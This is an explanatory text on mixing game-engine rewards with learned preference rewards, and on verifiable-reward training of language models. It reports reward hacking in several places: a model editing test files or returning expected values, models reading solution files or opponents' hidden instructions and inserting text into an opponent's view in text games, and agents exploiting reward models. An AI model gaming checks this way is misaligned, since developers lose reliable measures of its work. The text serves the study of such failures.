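Even with an up-to-date reward, an agent may adapt slowly. In *What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) followed an agent through real updates to the card game Slay the Spire 2. The agent recovered within hours from an update whose effect came from one card, and it kept its earlier skills. It recovered slowly from an update whose effects were spread over 40 cards. It also rarely rediscovered options it had abandoned.

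That agent learned from its own play, so the study doesn't test an outdated preference reward. But it suggests that collecting new judgements after an update may not be enough. If the companion bot stopped using a tactic because raters once disliked it, the bot may never try it again, even if an update makes the tactic useful and the new reward model would score it highly.

Wang and colleagues could also undo individual changes within an update. A developer whose reward model has become unreliable could likewise restore the old rules one at a time, record new clips under each version, and check which change makes the model's predictions differ from raters' judgments.

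## Testing which reward the finished agent serves

An agent can earn high rewards from both the engine and the reward model and still fail at what its developer wanted. Training optimises the agent for both rewards, which can produce exploits such as the hallucinated Oracle in NetHack, so the final test needs measurements that had no influence on training.

Even an accurate success rate can hide a problem. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer. The reward came from either a reward model that scores camera images or the simulator's record of whether the task was complete. They did five training runs of equal length with each reward.

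| | Opened the middle drawer | Failed and opened the upper drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Trained on the reward model | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| Trained on the simulator's record | 31.1% | 15.7% |

The reward model raised the success rate and passed the usual accuracy check. Given one success and one failure from the untrained robot, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. But when the failure involved the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, close to guessing. In most other failures the robot made little progress, so they were easy to recognise and kept the overall accuracy high. The wrong-drawer problem also appeared when the researchers ran the trained policies on a physical robot.

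### Three agents from one starting point

To separate the effects of the two rewards, the developer can train one agent on the engine reward, one on the preference reward and one on both. All three should start from the same policy and have the same network, computing budget and tuning effort. If raters keep labelling during training, the two agents that use the preference reward need the same number of labels. Testing the starting policy too will show whether a fault was there before training.

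Each agent also needs to be trained with several random seeds. A permutation test can compare two rewards by calculating how often randomly reassigning the runs between them would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. With three runs per reward, there are only 20 ways to divide the six runs, so the two-sided p-value can't be lower than 2/20, or 0.1, even if every run with one reward beats every run with the other. With five runs per reward, there are 252 ways and the minimum is 0.008, the value Luo and colleagues report for wrong-drawer failures.

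If raters like the hybrid agent no more than the engine-only agent, the preference reward may be too weak to affect training. If the preference-only agent beats the hybrid on both the task and human judgement, the engine reward is probably making the agent worse. A fault that appears only in the hybrid may be misalignment by composition. The developer can test for this by correcting the suspected flaw and retraining, as Klissarov and colleagues did with the Oracle check.

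### Reading the trade-off curve

Repeating the hybrid training with different weights shows how much task performance the agent gives up for human approval. Task performance should be an outcome such as matches won, not the points used as a reward. For human judgement, new raters can compare each agent with the same engine-only agent. Suppose the companion bot's developer gets these results:

| Weight on teamwork | Matches won | Preferred to the engine-only bot |
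|---|---|---|
| 0 (engine only) | 60% | 50% by definition |
| 0.5 | 62% | 58% |
| 1 | 59% | 68% |
| 2 | 51% | 70% |
| 4 | 48% | 59% |
| Preference only | 35% | 46% |

On a plot with matches won on the horizontal axis and preference on the vertical, better bots lie towards the upper right. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.5 improves both measures. Going from 0.5 to 1 lowers wins by three points and raises preference by ten. The next increase lowers wins by eight points and raises preference by only two, a gain that could easily be chance.

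Both measures fall at weights above 2. If the reward model's score is still rising there, the bot is probably exploiting the reward model. Only the bots trained at weights 0.5, 1 and 2 are worth considering, because at least one of them beats each of the other bots on both measures. Choosing among the three is a design decision. If a wide gap between two neighbouring points remains after testing the weights in between, the weighted sum may be skipping compromises, as it did with the balanced style of play.

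The best of six noisy results is partly due to luck. After choosing a weight, the developer should therefore use it to train agents from new seeds and test them with another group of new raters.

Both axes are necessary because, as in Hanabi, one doesn't reliably predict the other. In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026), 15 people played against three types of agent. The agent trained only by reinforcement learning won 1.1% of its matches, and five people chose it as the most human-like. A behaviour tree, which follows hand-written rules, won 13.3%, but only one person chose it.

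### Blind comparisons by new raters

The people who trained the reward model shouldn't also judge the final agent, because the test would then repeat any unusual tastes they have. A basic procedure has five steps:

1. Recruit raters who neither labelled the training data nor worked on the agent.
2. Record all the agents on the same maps, with the same starting positions, teammates and camera view.
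3. Choose clips at random, hide which agent is playing and randomise the order.
4. Ask one specific question, allow ties and ask for a short reason.
5. Decide beforehand how many comparisons to collect and how to count ties.

*RTSGameBench* (2026) used much of this procedure to compare computer-generated strategy games. Its four raters had not helped design the benchmark, and they played both games in each pair without knowing the source of either. For a companion bot, some raters should likewise play alongside it, since a video may not show how frustrating a teammate is.

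The camera view can change how people judge an agent. *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (Świechowski and Ślęzak, 2025) describes earlier research in which people judged bots more accurately from a third-person view than from a first-person one.

The choice of clips can also make an agent look better than it is. *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (2026) ranked 25 recordings of each agent by task success and human-likeness, then drew clips only from the top five. This treats the agents equally, but an agent that behaves strangely in 80% of its episodes could still look good.

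### What 200 comparisons can show

Suppose raters prefer the hybrid bot in 120 of 200 independent comparisons, or 60%. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 6.8 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 53% to 67%. The result is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true preference could be anywhere from slight to substantial. Narrowing the margin to 3 points would take about 1,000 comparisons.

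Ties reduce the information further. If 40% of the 200 answers are ties and the bot wins 60% of the remaining 120, the interval widens to 51% to 69%.

This arithmetic fails when the same people answer repeatedly. A rater who dislikes sudden camera movements may choose the smoother bot 20 times in a row. The later answers confirm that person's taste but reveal little about anyone else's. If each rater makes m comparisons and the correlation between one rater's answers is ρ, the effective number of independent comparisons is roughly

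N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ten raters, 20 comparisons each and a correlation of only 0.1 between answers from the same rater, the 200 answers are worth about 69 independent ones. The interval becomes 48% to 72%, which includes 50%, or no preference. *Game-Creation-Agents* (2026) collected its 200 choices this way, with ten people each judging the same 20 pairs of games. Repeating the pairs limits the evidence further, because one unusually good or bad game affects ten answers.

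For a fixed budget, recruiting more raters is usually better than asking each one for more answers. The developer can estimate the confidence interval by repeatedly resampling raters, each with all their answers, instead of single answers. The same applies to clips and training seeds, since thousands of judgements of one trained bot can't show how a bot trained from another seed will turn out.

### Looking for what raters miss

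Some faults are too rare or subtle for raters to notice in short clips, so before training, the developer should choose several engine statistics to record but not reward. For the companion bot, these might include how often a teammate dies within its reach and how long it spends away from the fight. Limits on these statistics can also serve as pass marks, like the contact-time limit in the Gran Turismo experiments.

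Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, found that rewarding only wins did not reliably teach language models to play games such as Werewolf and Avalon. They then rewarded skills such as working out other players' hidden roles, and used the win rate mainly to check whether those skills helped in full games.

The developer should also watch the episodes with the highest engine reward, the highest preference reward and the highest total. If an exploit occurs in 1% of episodes, a random sample of 50 has a 60% chance of missing it, but an exploit that produces a high reward will be near the top of at least one of these three rankings. Wrong-drawer failures would be harder to find this way because the reward model scored them about as highly as successes, so it helps to group failures by type and check each group's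 average score. Luo and colleagues found they could do this before training. A type of failure tends to become more common when it scores higher than the behaviour it would replace.

Finally, the developer should continue training well past the planned stopping point, perhaps to three times the planned length, and have raters compare clips from before and after that point. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) shows why. It trained a language model to satisfy lists of grading criteria for medical answers. The training reward and a separate test score rose together until around step 240, when the test score peaked at 31.2%. The test score then declined while the training reward kept rising to 72%.

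A fall in approval is strong evidence of exploitation, but not every flawed reward causes one. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that is always too high by the same amount. It still ranks every answer correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring answer does no harm. Approval can also keep rising while a less visible fault spreads, so the longer run should include the unrewarded statistics.

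### BASALT: Minecraft tasks without an engine reward

The MineRL BASALT competitions of 2021 and 2022 tested agents on goals that are difficult to write as an engine reward. The agents had to complete four tasks in Minecraft:

- find a cave without digging down to it
- build a beautiful waterfall and take a scenic picture of it
- build a pen beside a village house and put at least two animals of the same kind in it, without harming the village
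- build a house in the style of the village and give a short tour

The organisers provided recordings of people doing the tasks but no reward function. Human judges watched two agents attempt the same task in the same world and chose the better one or called a draw. TrueSkill, a rating system that also estimates the uncertainty in each score, converted their choices into scores.

Teams could write rules by hand, but in a discussion of *BASALT: A Benchmark for Learning from Human Feedback*, an organiser predicted that hand-written rules would not perform well unless teams spent a very large amount of time on them. Partly scripted agents won the competition in both years. In 2021, team KAIROS combined hand-written behaviours with navigation learned from human play and an image classifier trained on about 82,000 labelled images. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning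 from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives its average score as 0.67, against 0.61 and 0.55 for the next two teams. The organisers thought another round of judging might change that order. KAIROS led because it scored 2.81 on the waterfall task, and it was close to average on the other three.

The third-placed team, NotYourRL, trained a reward model that predicted the preferred clip more than 80% of the time on every task. Training the agent with this reward model produced no visible improvement, so the team submitted an agent that only imitated people. The reward model's labels came from simple rules, such as always preferring human play to the agent's, which probably taught it little about how to do the tasks.

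In 2022, the judging was more informative, with draws in 28% to 44% of comparisons, compared with 80% the year before. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports 3,049 valid comparisons from 65 people. The organisers required a written reason for each choice, which helped them remove 417 poor answers. The winner, GoUp, used scripts for the parts of each task that its designers could describe and machine learning for the rest. It averaged 0.73, while two expert humans scored 2.17 and 2.43. KAIROS switched to a combination of imitation and human preferences and scored −0.36, slightly below the organisers' imitation baseline of −0.32.

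These results show that hand-written knowledge was more effective within the competition's limits, which allowed four days of computing and ten hours of human feedback for all four tasks. They are weaker evidence about what preferences could achieve with more computing and feedback.

GoUp also shows why a success rate can't replace human judges. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) later analyzed the same comparisons and found that GoUp created waterfalls almost as reliably as people but did worse at choosing a location and taking a good picture. The paper recommends using human judges for any final BASALT evaluation and checking their answers by including an agent that acts at random. If that agent scores well on anything except avoiding harm, something is wrong with the test.

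In *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026) returned to the four tasks with an agent called Mirror. One part of Mirror learns from videos of human play to predict what should happen next, and another learns by trial and error which actions make it happen. Mirror used no engine reward and no record of the players' actions.

| Task | Mirror | GoUp | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
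| Cave | 82% | 36% | 95% |
| Waterfall | 36% | 36% | 100% |
| Animal pen | 0% | 18% | 95% |
| House | 0% | 91% | 100% |

The agents' percentages are all consistent with 11 attempts per task, the number of test worlds in the benchmark. If each agent made 11 attempts, Mirror found nine caves, and the 95% interval for its success rate is about 52% to 95%. The table also measures only whether agents completed a task, not how well they did it. GoUp's success rate on houses is close to the human rate, but the 2022 judges scored its houses 1.11, compared with about 2.3 for the human players.

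### Judging whether play looks human

Developers sometimes want an agent that people could mistake for a human player. In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) tested three trained agents that each took about 12 seconds to reach a target in a combat game. For each of six pairs, judges saw a clip of a person beside a clip of an agent and chose the one that moved more like a human.

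The median judge was right 83% of the time for two of the agents, whose rewards covered only reaching the goal quickly and safely. The third agent was also penalized for swinging the camera, hitting walls and moving too slowly, and it could turn in smaller steps. For this agent, median accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing. All three agents were about equally fast, so task performance could not have revealed the difference.

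The researchers counted an agent as human-like if the 95% interval for the judges' median accuracy included 50%. An agent can pass this test more easily in a small study, because fewer judges produce a wider interval. A stricter rule would require the whole interval to lie within a range chosen beforehand, such as 45% to 55%. Each agent's judges also all saw the same six pairs of clips, so the results from the third agent's 92 judges are much better evidence about those clips than about the agent's play in general.

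The wording of the question was also ambiguous. Some judges considered how a person would walk in real life, while others considered how a player would control a character. A sideways dodge might look human by the second standard but not the first.

Later studies have used simulated robot hands. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) restricted agents to short action sequences learned from human recordings. People easily recognised ordinary reward-trained agents as non-human but struggled to distinguish the restricted ones from people. An agent that looks human is not necessarily a good teammate, though, since clumsy or selfish players can look human too.

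### From symptom to next test

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The hybrid agent plays like the engine-only agent | The engine reward dominates the updates | Compute the same update with and without the preference reward |
| The engine reward rises but the agent wins no more often | The agent is exploiting an engine signal | Watch the episodes with the highest engine reward |
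| The preference reward rises but new raters' approval falls | The agent is exploiting the reward model | Label its highest-scoring episodes, retrain the model and repeat the long run |
| Success and one type of failure rise together | The reward model scores that failure too highly | Compare its average score with those of successes and other failures |
| A fault appears only with both rewards | One reward taught a skill that exploits the other | Correct the suspected flaw and retrain with everything else unchanged |
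| Play jumps between extremes as the weight changes | The weighted sum skips compromises | Try weights in between, then an engine floor |
| New raters disagree with the original ones | The groups have different tastes or understood the question differently | Give both groups the same clips and instructions |
| The best reward changes from seed to seed | Training is unstable | Train more seeds before recruiting more raters |

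## Comparison with verifiable-reward training of language models

Developers of large language models also combine rewards computed by a program with rewards that predict people's preferences. In *verifiable-reward training*, a program checks the model's output, and the result is the reward for reinforcement learning. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) explains that this is much like training on a preference reward, with a checking function in place of the reward model.

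### One answer and one test

Suppose a model must add the whole numbers from 1 to 100. It writes out its reasoning and puts its final answer in a box. A program compares the boxed answer with the stored answer, 5,050, and gives 1 point for a match and 0 otherwise. A coding task might be to write a function that returns the largest number in a list. The program runs the function on test lists such as [3, 9, 4] and gives 1 point if every result is right.

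These checks take little more computation than reading a score from a game engine, and they have the same weakness: they confirm only what someone programmed them to check. A model that guessed 5,050 would still get the point, and so would a function that always returns 9 if 3, 9, 4 were the only test. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* cites a real case from Anthropic, whose Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes returned the expected test values directly or edited the test files instead of writing a general solution. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues argue that rewarding only the final answer encourages models to guess and to make up their reasoning. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had called rule-based checks "resistant to manipulation or exploitation", which is truer of checking a boxed number than of running tests that a model can edit.

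Checkers also reject correct answers. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) tested several on 750 answers to maths problems chosen because their answers are hard to check. The strictest program recognised only 10.1% of the correct answers and the best one 68.4%, though both accepted almost no wrong ones. A reward model trained on maths recognised 91.7% with a low pass mark, but only 67.7% of the answers it accepted were correct. Engines make this mistake less often because they record their own events instead of interpreting text.

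### Scored once or thousands of times

A checker normally scores an answer once, after the model has finished. Repeating a correct line earns no extra reward, so a model can't accumulate reward within a single maths answer the way the CoastRunners agent did by looping in the lagoon.

Credit assignment is no easier for language models than for game agents. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's account of training a reasoning model, an answer could run to tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers sampled 16 answers to each question and compared their rewards using group relative policy optimization (GRPO). If all 16 follow the required format and 4 are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in a correct answer, including any mistakes the model later fixed. If all or none are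 correct, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

This coarse signal, which consisted only of rewards for correct answers and the right format, still raised the score of one version, R1-Zero, from 15.6% to 77.9% on a mathematics competition.

Games and language tasks don't always differ in how many rewards they give. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) describes agents for the card game Exploding Kittens, where the only reward is a win or a loss at the end. *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) has two copies of a model talk to each other over many steps, and passes the final reward back to earlier messages with a decay factor. With a factor of 0.9, for example, a final reward of 1 would give the last message 1, the one before it 0.9 and the one before that 0.81. This decay gives too little credit to an early message that decided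 the outcome.

*GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) limits loops more directly. It provides 303 text versions of games and similar tasks for training language models, caps every episode at 512 steps and keeps the total reward between −1 and 1. An agent might still find a loop, but it can't earn more than the best honest result allowed by the cap.

### Different prompts or the same play

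DeepSeek-R1's final stage of reinforcement learning used both automated checks and preference models, but mostly on different prompts. Programs checked answers to maths, coding and logic questions. For general requests, either a helpfulness model or a safety model scored the answer, depending on which dataset the request came from. The researchers used preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because they found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. For the same reason, they used no reward models on the reasoning questions. DeepSeek-V3, rather than people, chose between the answers in all 66,000 pairs used to train the helpfulness model.

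*Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025) gives a formula for a similar division, which uses the rule's score if a program can check the response and the reward model's score if the question is open-ended. Both rewards still train the same network, so their updates can conflict, but rarely over the same sentence. A model can learn to be brief in algebra and warm when it gives advice. The companion bot's rewards can't be separated this way, because each choice to shoot or shield affects both its hits and its teamwork score.

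DeepSeek-R1 did not completely separate programmed rewards from human preferences. R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so the researchers added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. Like the collision penalties in Gran Turismo, this reward expressed a human preference as a program. They applied it to both reasoning and general prompts, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

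Other projects score every output both ways. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) combines a correctness score for each sentence with a reward based on comparing the whole answer with a reference answer, although a trained model supplies the correctness score too. The GDPO and CorrGRPO experiments described earlier also gave each output several rewards.

Tao and colleagues provide the clearest comparison with a hybrid reward. Their method, HERO, uses the checker as a gate. It separates the answers that the checker accepts from those it rejects, then rescales the reward model's scores within each group. Rejected answers receive between −α and +α, and accepted ones between 1 − β and 1 + β. Here is an example with both limits set to 0.05:

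| Answer | Checker | Reward model | Simple sum | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.05 |
| Correct but clumsy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Wrong but persuasive | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.05 |
| Wrong and confused | 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.05 |

Under the simple sum, the persuasive wrong answer ties for first place. With HERO, no rejected answer can overtake an accepted one. A model with 4 billion parameters, trained on 2,000 easily checked problems, gave these results:

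| Reward | Easily checked tests | Hard-to-check tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 56.4% | 54.6% |
| Checker alone | 58.3% | 57.1% |
| HERO | 62.0% | 66.3% |

When the training problems were hard to check, HERO's lead over the reward model alone shrank to 1.7 points on the easily checked tests. Training with the checker alone left the model slightly worse than before reinforcement learning.

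The gate does not protect questions on which the checker rejects every answer. HERO still spreads the scores of these answers from −0.05 to +0.05, and standard GRPO would enlarge those differences to full-sized advantages. The reward model alone then determines what the model learns from these questions. This lets the model learn from its hardest questions, but it also lets the reward model's errors take full effect.

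HERO's reward model also rates mathematical quality, so both of its signals serve the same goal. If the companion bot's developer used winning as the gate, a win where the bot abandoned its teammate would always score higher than a narrow loss with excellent teamwork. A gate makes more sense for behavior that players would never accept in exchange for anything else, such as shooting teammates.

### Starting points and anchors

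Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text and can give many sensible answers. Developers often preserve this ability by anchoring the model to a reference policy. They penalise the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from that policy's. If the companion bot's reference policy shoots half the time and the new policy shoots 90% of the time, the divergence is

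0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

DeepSeek-R1's training penalized divergence from the reference policy only weakly, with a coefficient of 0.001. It also replaced the reference policy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could move far from its starting point in stages.

An agent that starts from scratch has no learned behavior to preserve. The Atari agents in the 2017 preference experiments began with random play, and a strong penalty for departing from their initial policy would have kept them near it. Such a penalty becomes useful once the agent can play, for example after imitation learning, although the jump-pad agents learned without one.

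Google DeepMind's game agent in *SIMA 2* began as a language model, Gemini Flash-Lite. Its training had two main stages:

1. It learned to imitate, mostly from recordings of people playing. The researchers added examples with reasoning and dialogue, along with some of Gemini's ordinary training data to preserve its other abilities.
2. It learned by reinforcement on tasks made up of a saved game state, an instruction and a program that checked for success. Some tasks also had shaped rewards, which encouraged it to follow instructions.

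The first stage was important because knowledge of language is not enough to play. Without game training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of the tasks and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%. But the two stages of training lowered the model's score by 15.4% on a maths test, 8.4% on coding and 19.5% on science.

People judged whether attempts succeeded and which of two attempts was better. DeepMind used these judgements to evaluate agents and to calibrate the separate Gemini judge described earlier, but not as a reward in the second stage. Programs evaluated many tasks in commercial games by reading text on the screen. To exclude accidental successes, the researchers required the text to stay on screen for several seconds in some tasks and limited how much the agent could do after finishing in others. Human raters evaluated tasks that were hard to check by program. SIMA 2 roughly doubled its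 predecessor's success rate on both groups of tasks, so it improved even where programs could not easily measure success. Imitating people may account for much of this improvement.

### Training a language model on game outcomes

In *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, Liu, Che and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to play Freeciv, a strategy game about building an empire. The agent played games of up to 120 turns against three built-in bots, aiming for a high final score. The researchers used no KL penalty, so even language-model agents are not always trained to stay close to a reference model.

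The running score often wasn't a good guide to the final score. In 26% of the pairs of Freeciv positions compared, the position with the higher current score led to the lower final score (a *scoreboard trap*). Across eight strategy games, the rate of such traps ranged from 8% to 68%.

A learned judge can make the same mistake. Five leading language models picked the better position in only 26% to 34% of the trap pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Liu and colleagues then trained two smaller judges on the same pairs, one using GPT-5.6's preferences and the other using how the games ended. The first was right 39% of the time and the second 61%. People who compare short clips may make similar mistakes, but the study tested only language models.

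A version of the second judge, trained on more data, supplied rewards during play. It predicted the final score from each position, and the agent learned from changes in that prediction. Suppose the prediction goes from 10 to 14 to 12, and the game ends with a score of 15. The changes are +4, −2 and a final correction of +3, which add up to 5 because the intermediate predictions cancel, as in potential-based shaping. The researchers multiplied each later change by another factor of 0.9, giving 4 − 1.8 + 2.43 = 4.63, so changes soon after a decision counted more.

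| Reward | Final score over a full game |
|---|---|
| Before training | 7.38 |
| Judge alone | 21.30 |
| Running score early, judge later | 22.37 |
| End-of-game score alone | 23.21 |
| Running score alone | 23.29 |
| End-of-game score early, judge later | 23.35 |

Training on game outcomes tripled the agent's score, but the best combination of rewards beat the running score by only 0.06 points. The judge helped much more in the phase of training that began with 80 turns left, raising scores by 8.94 points, compared with 5.04 for the end-of-game score. None of these rewards included human judgements, so the study shows how to mix an engine reward with a learned one but not what players would like.

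### Planted flaws in text games

A game agent that starts from scratch usually has to stumble on an exploit and receive a reward before it can learn to repeat it. A language model can sometimes find one by reading. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* measured this by giving models access to a simulated file system while they played text games such as Wordle and Battleship. The researchers planted four kinds of flaw:

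- a file containing the solution
- a bug in the game's code, which the model could read
- a file containing the opponent's private instructions
- a file that let the model insert text into what the opponent saw

In Wordle, where players guess a five-letter word, the bug filled in short guesses with letters from the secret word, so a model that submitted one letter could learn the other four. The table gives, for each of five models, the share of three-game runs in which it exploited a flaw at least once.

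| Model | Solution file | Code bug | Reading instructions | Inserting text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 9.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.8% | 40% | 31.4% | 2.9% | 19.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% | 20.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 12% | 50% | 28.6% | 0% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5-Codex | 23.6% | 40% | 26.5% | 2.9% | 23.3% |

The twelve models in the benchmark, published in May 2026, averaged 17.2%. Low rates for one flaw did not predict low rates for another, so a developer who tests for only one flaw could easily misjudge a model.

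Some of these cases are ambiguous because the standard instructions told models to follow the game's rules but did not forbid them to look at other files. In a separate experiment, explicitly forbidding exploits made them less frequent but did not eliminate them. In another, three of the models played ten games of Wordle in a row, and once a model had read the solution file, it almost always did so again.

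The rates describe how the models behaved without any training on these flawed games. They don't predict how often an agent would cheat after thousands of rewarded attempts, as the NetHack agent did with its hallucinated Oracle.

### Adding penalties during training

Preference rewards for language models fail much as they do in games. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models to write counselling replies and short stories. With the reward model as the only reward, about 60% of the counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic".

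Their method, Dynalize, looks for such habits while training continues. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent outputs with their reward-model scores and may propose one new penalty. A smaller model then checks every output for the habits on the current list. The reward is

r = r_P − 0.5 × (number of penalties that apply)

The system drops a penalty when no sampled output triggers it any more.

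| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Benchmark score at the end | Reward model's score near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Dynalize scored lower on the reward model and higher on the separate benchmarks, as expected if the penalties blocked exploits. It slowed the decline, but scores on both tasks still ended below their peaks.

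Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the counselling reward model by adding about 15,000 comparisons that targeted the known habits. Its accuracy on test comparisons barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, and a new policy exploited it through mostly different habits. As in the Atari experiments, a frozen reward model was not enough to prevent exploitation. Having the language model write several replies in a conversation did not prevent it either.

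### Which lessons transfer

Evolving penalties should be useful for game agents, and a game developer could often replace the language-model judge with an engine count. However, the developer would need to set the size of the penalty more carefully, because Dynalize applies each penalty at most once per reply. Suppose a faulty reward model gives the companion bot 0.01 points per step for pressing up against a healthy teammate. Over 600 steps the bot would earn 6 points, so a single penalty of 0.5 would leave it 5.5 points ahead. The developer would have to apply the penalty at every step or make it much larger.

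GRPO's comparison of several attempts can also be used for game agents, as when Liu and colleagues played eight games of Freeciv from each saved position. Starting the preference reward late, as DeepSeek did, may also suit a game agent that can already play. DeepSeek's choice of 400 steps won't transfer, because it depends on the reward model and on how fast the policy changes. The division by prompt won't transfer either, unless people's preferences and the engine's goal apply to separate parts of the game.

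Lessons from reward loops in games become more relevant to language models as the models take on long tasks with a reward at each step. Suppose a coding agent earns a point whenever a failing test starts to pass and loses nothing when a passing test starts to fail. It can collect points indefinitely by breaking and repairing the same feature. Rewarding the change in the number of passing tests would remove this incentive, as with the health reward described earlier. Scoreboard traps suggest that developers should also test whether passing more tests halfway through a task predicts a better finished program.

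That check is easiest when the developer can restore an earlier state and continue from it several times. This is possible in Freeciv and in a coding task run in a sealed test environment, but not in a conversation with a real customer. Self-play, which probably kept OpenAI Five from hoarding gold, is also limited to certain tasks, because it requires an opponent and a maths problem has none.

Skills learned from game rewards can also transfer. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 100 of their tasks, then tested it on a separate set of reasoning problems. It solved 63.5% of them, more than versions trained on maths or code. This result covers one small model and one set of problems, and better reasoning does not necessarily make a model a teammate people want.
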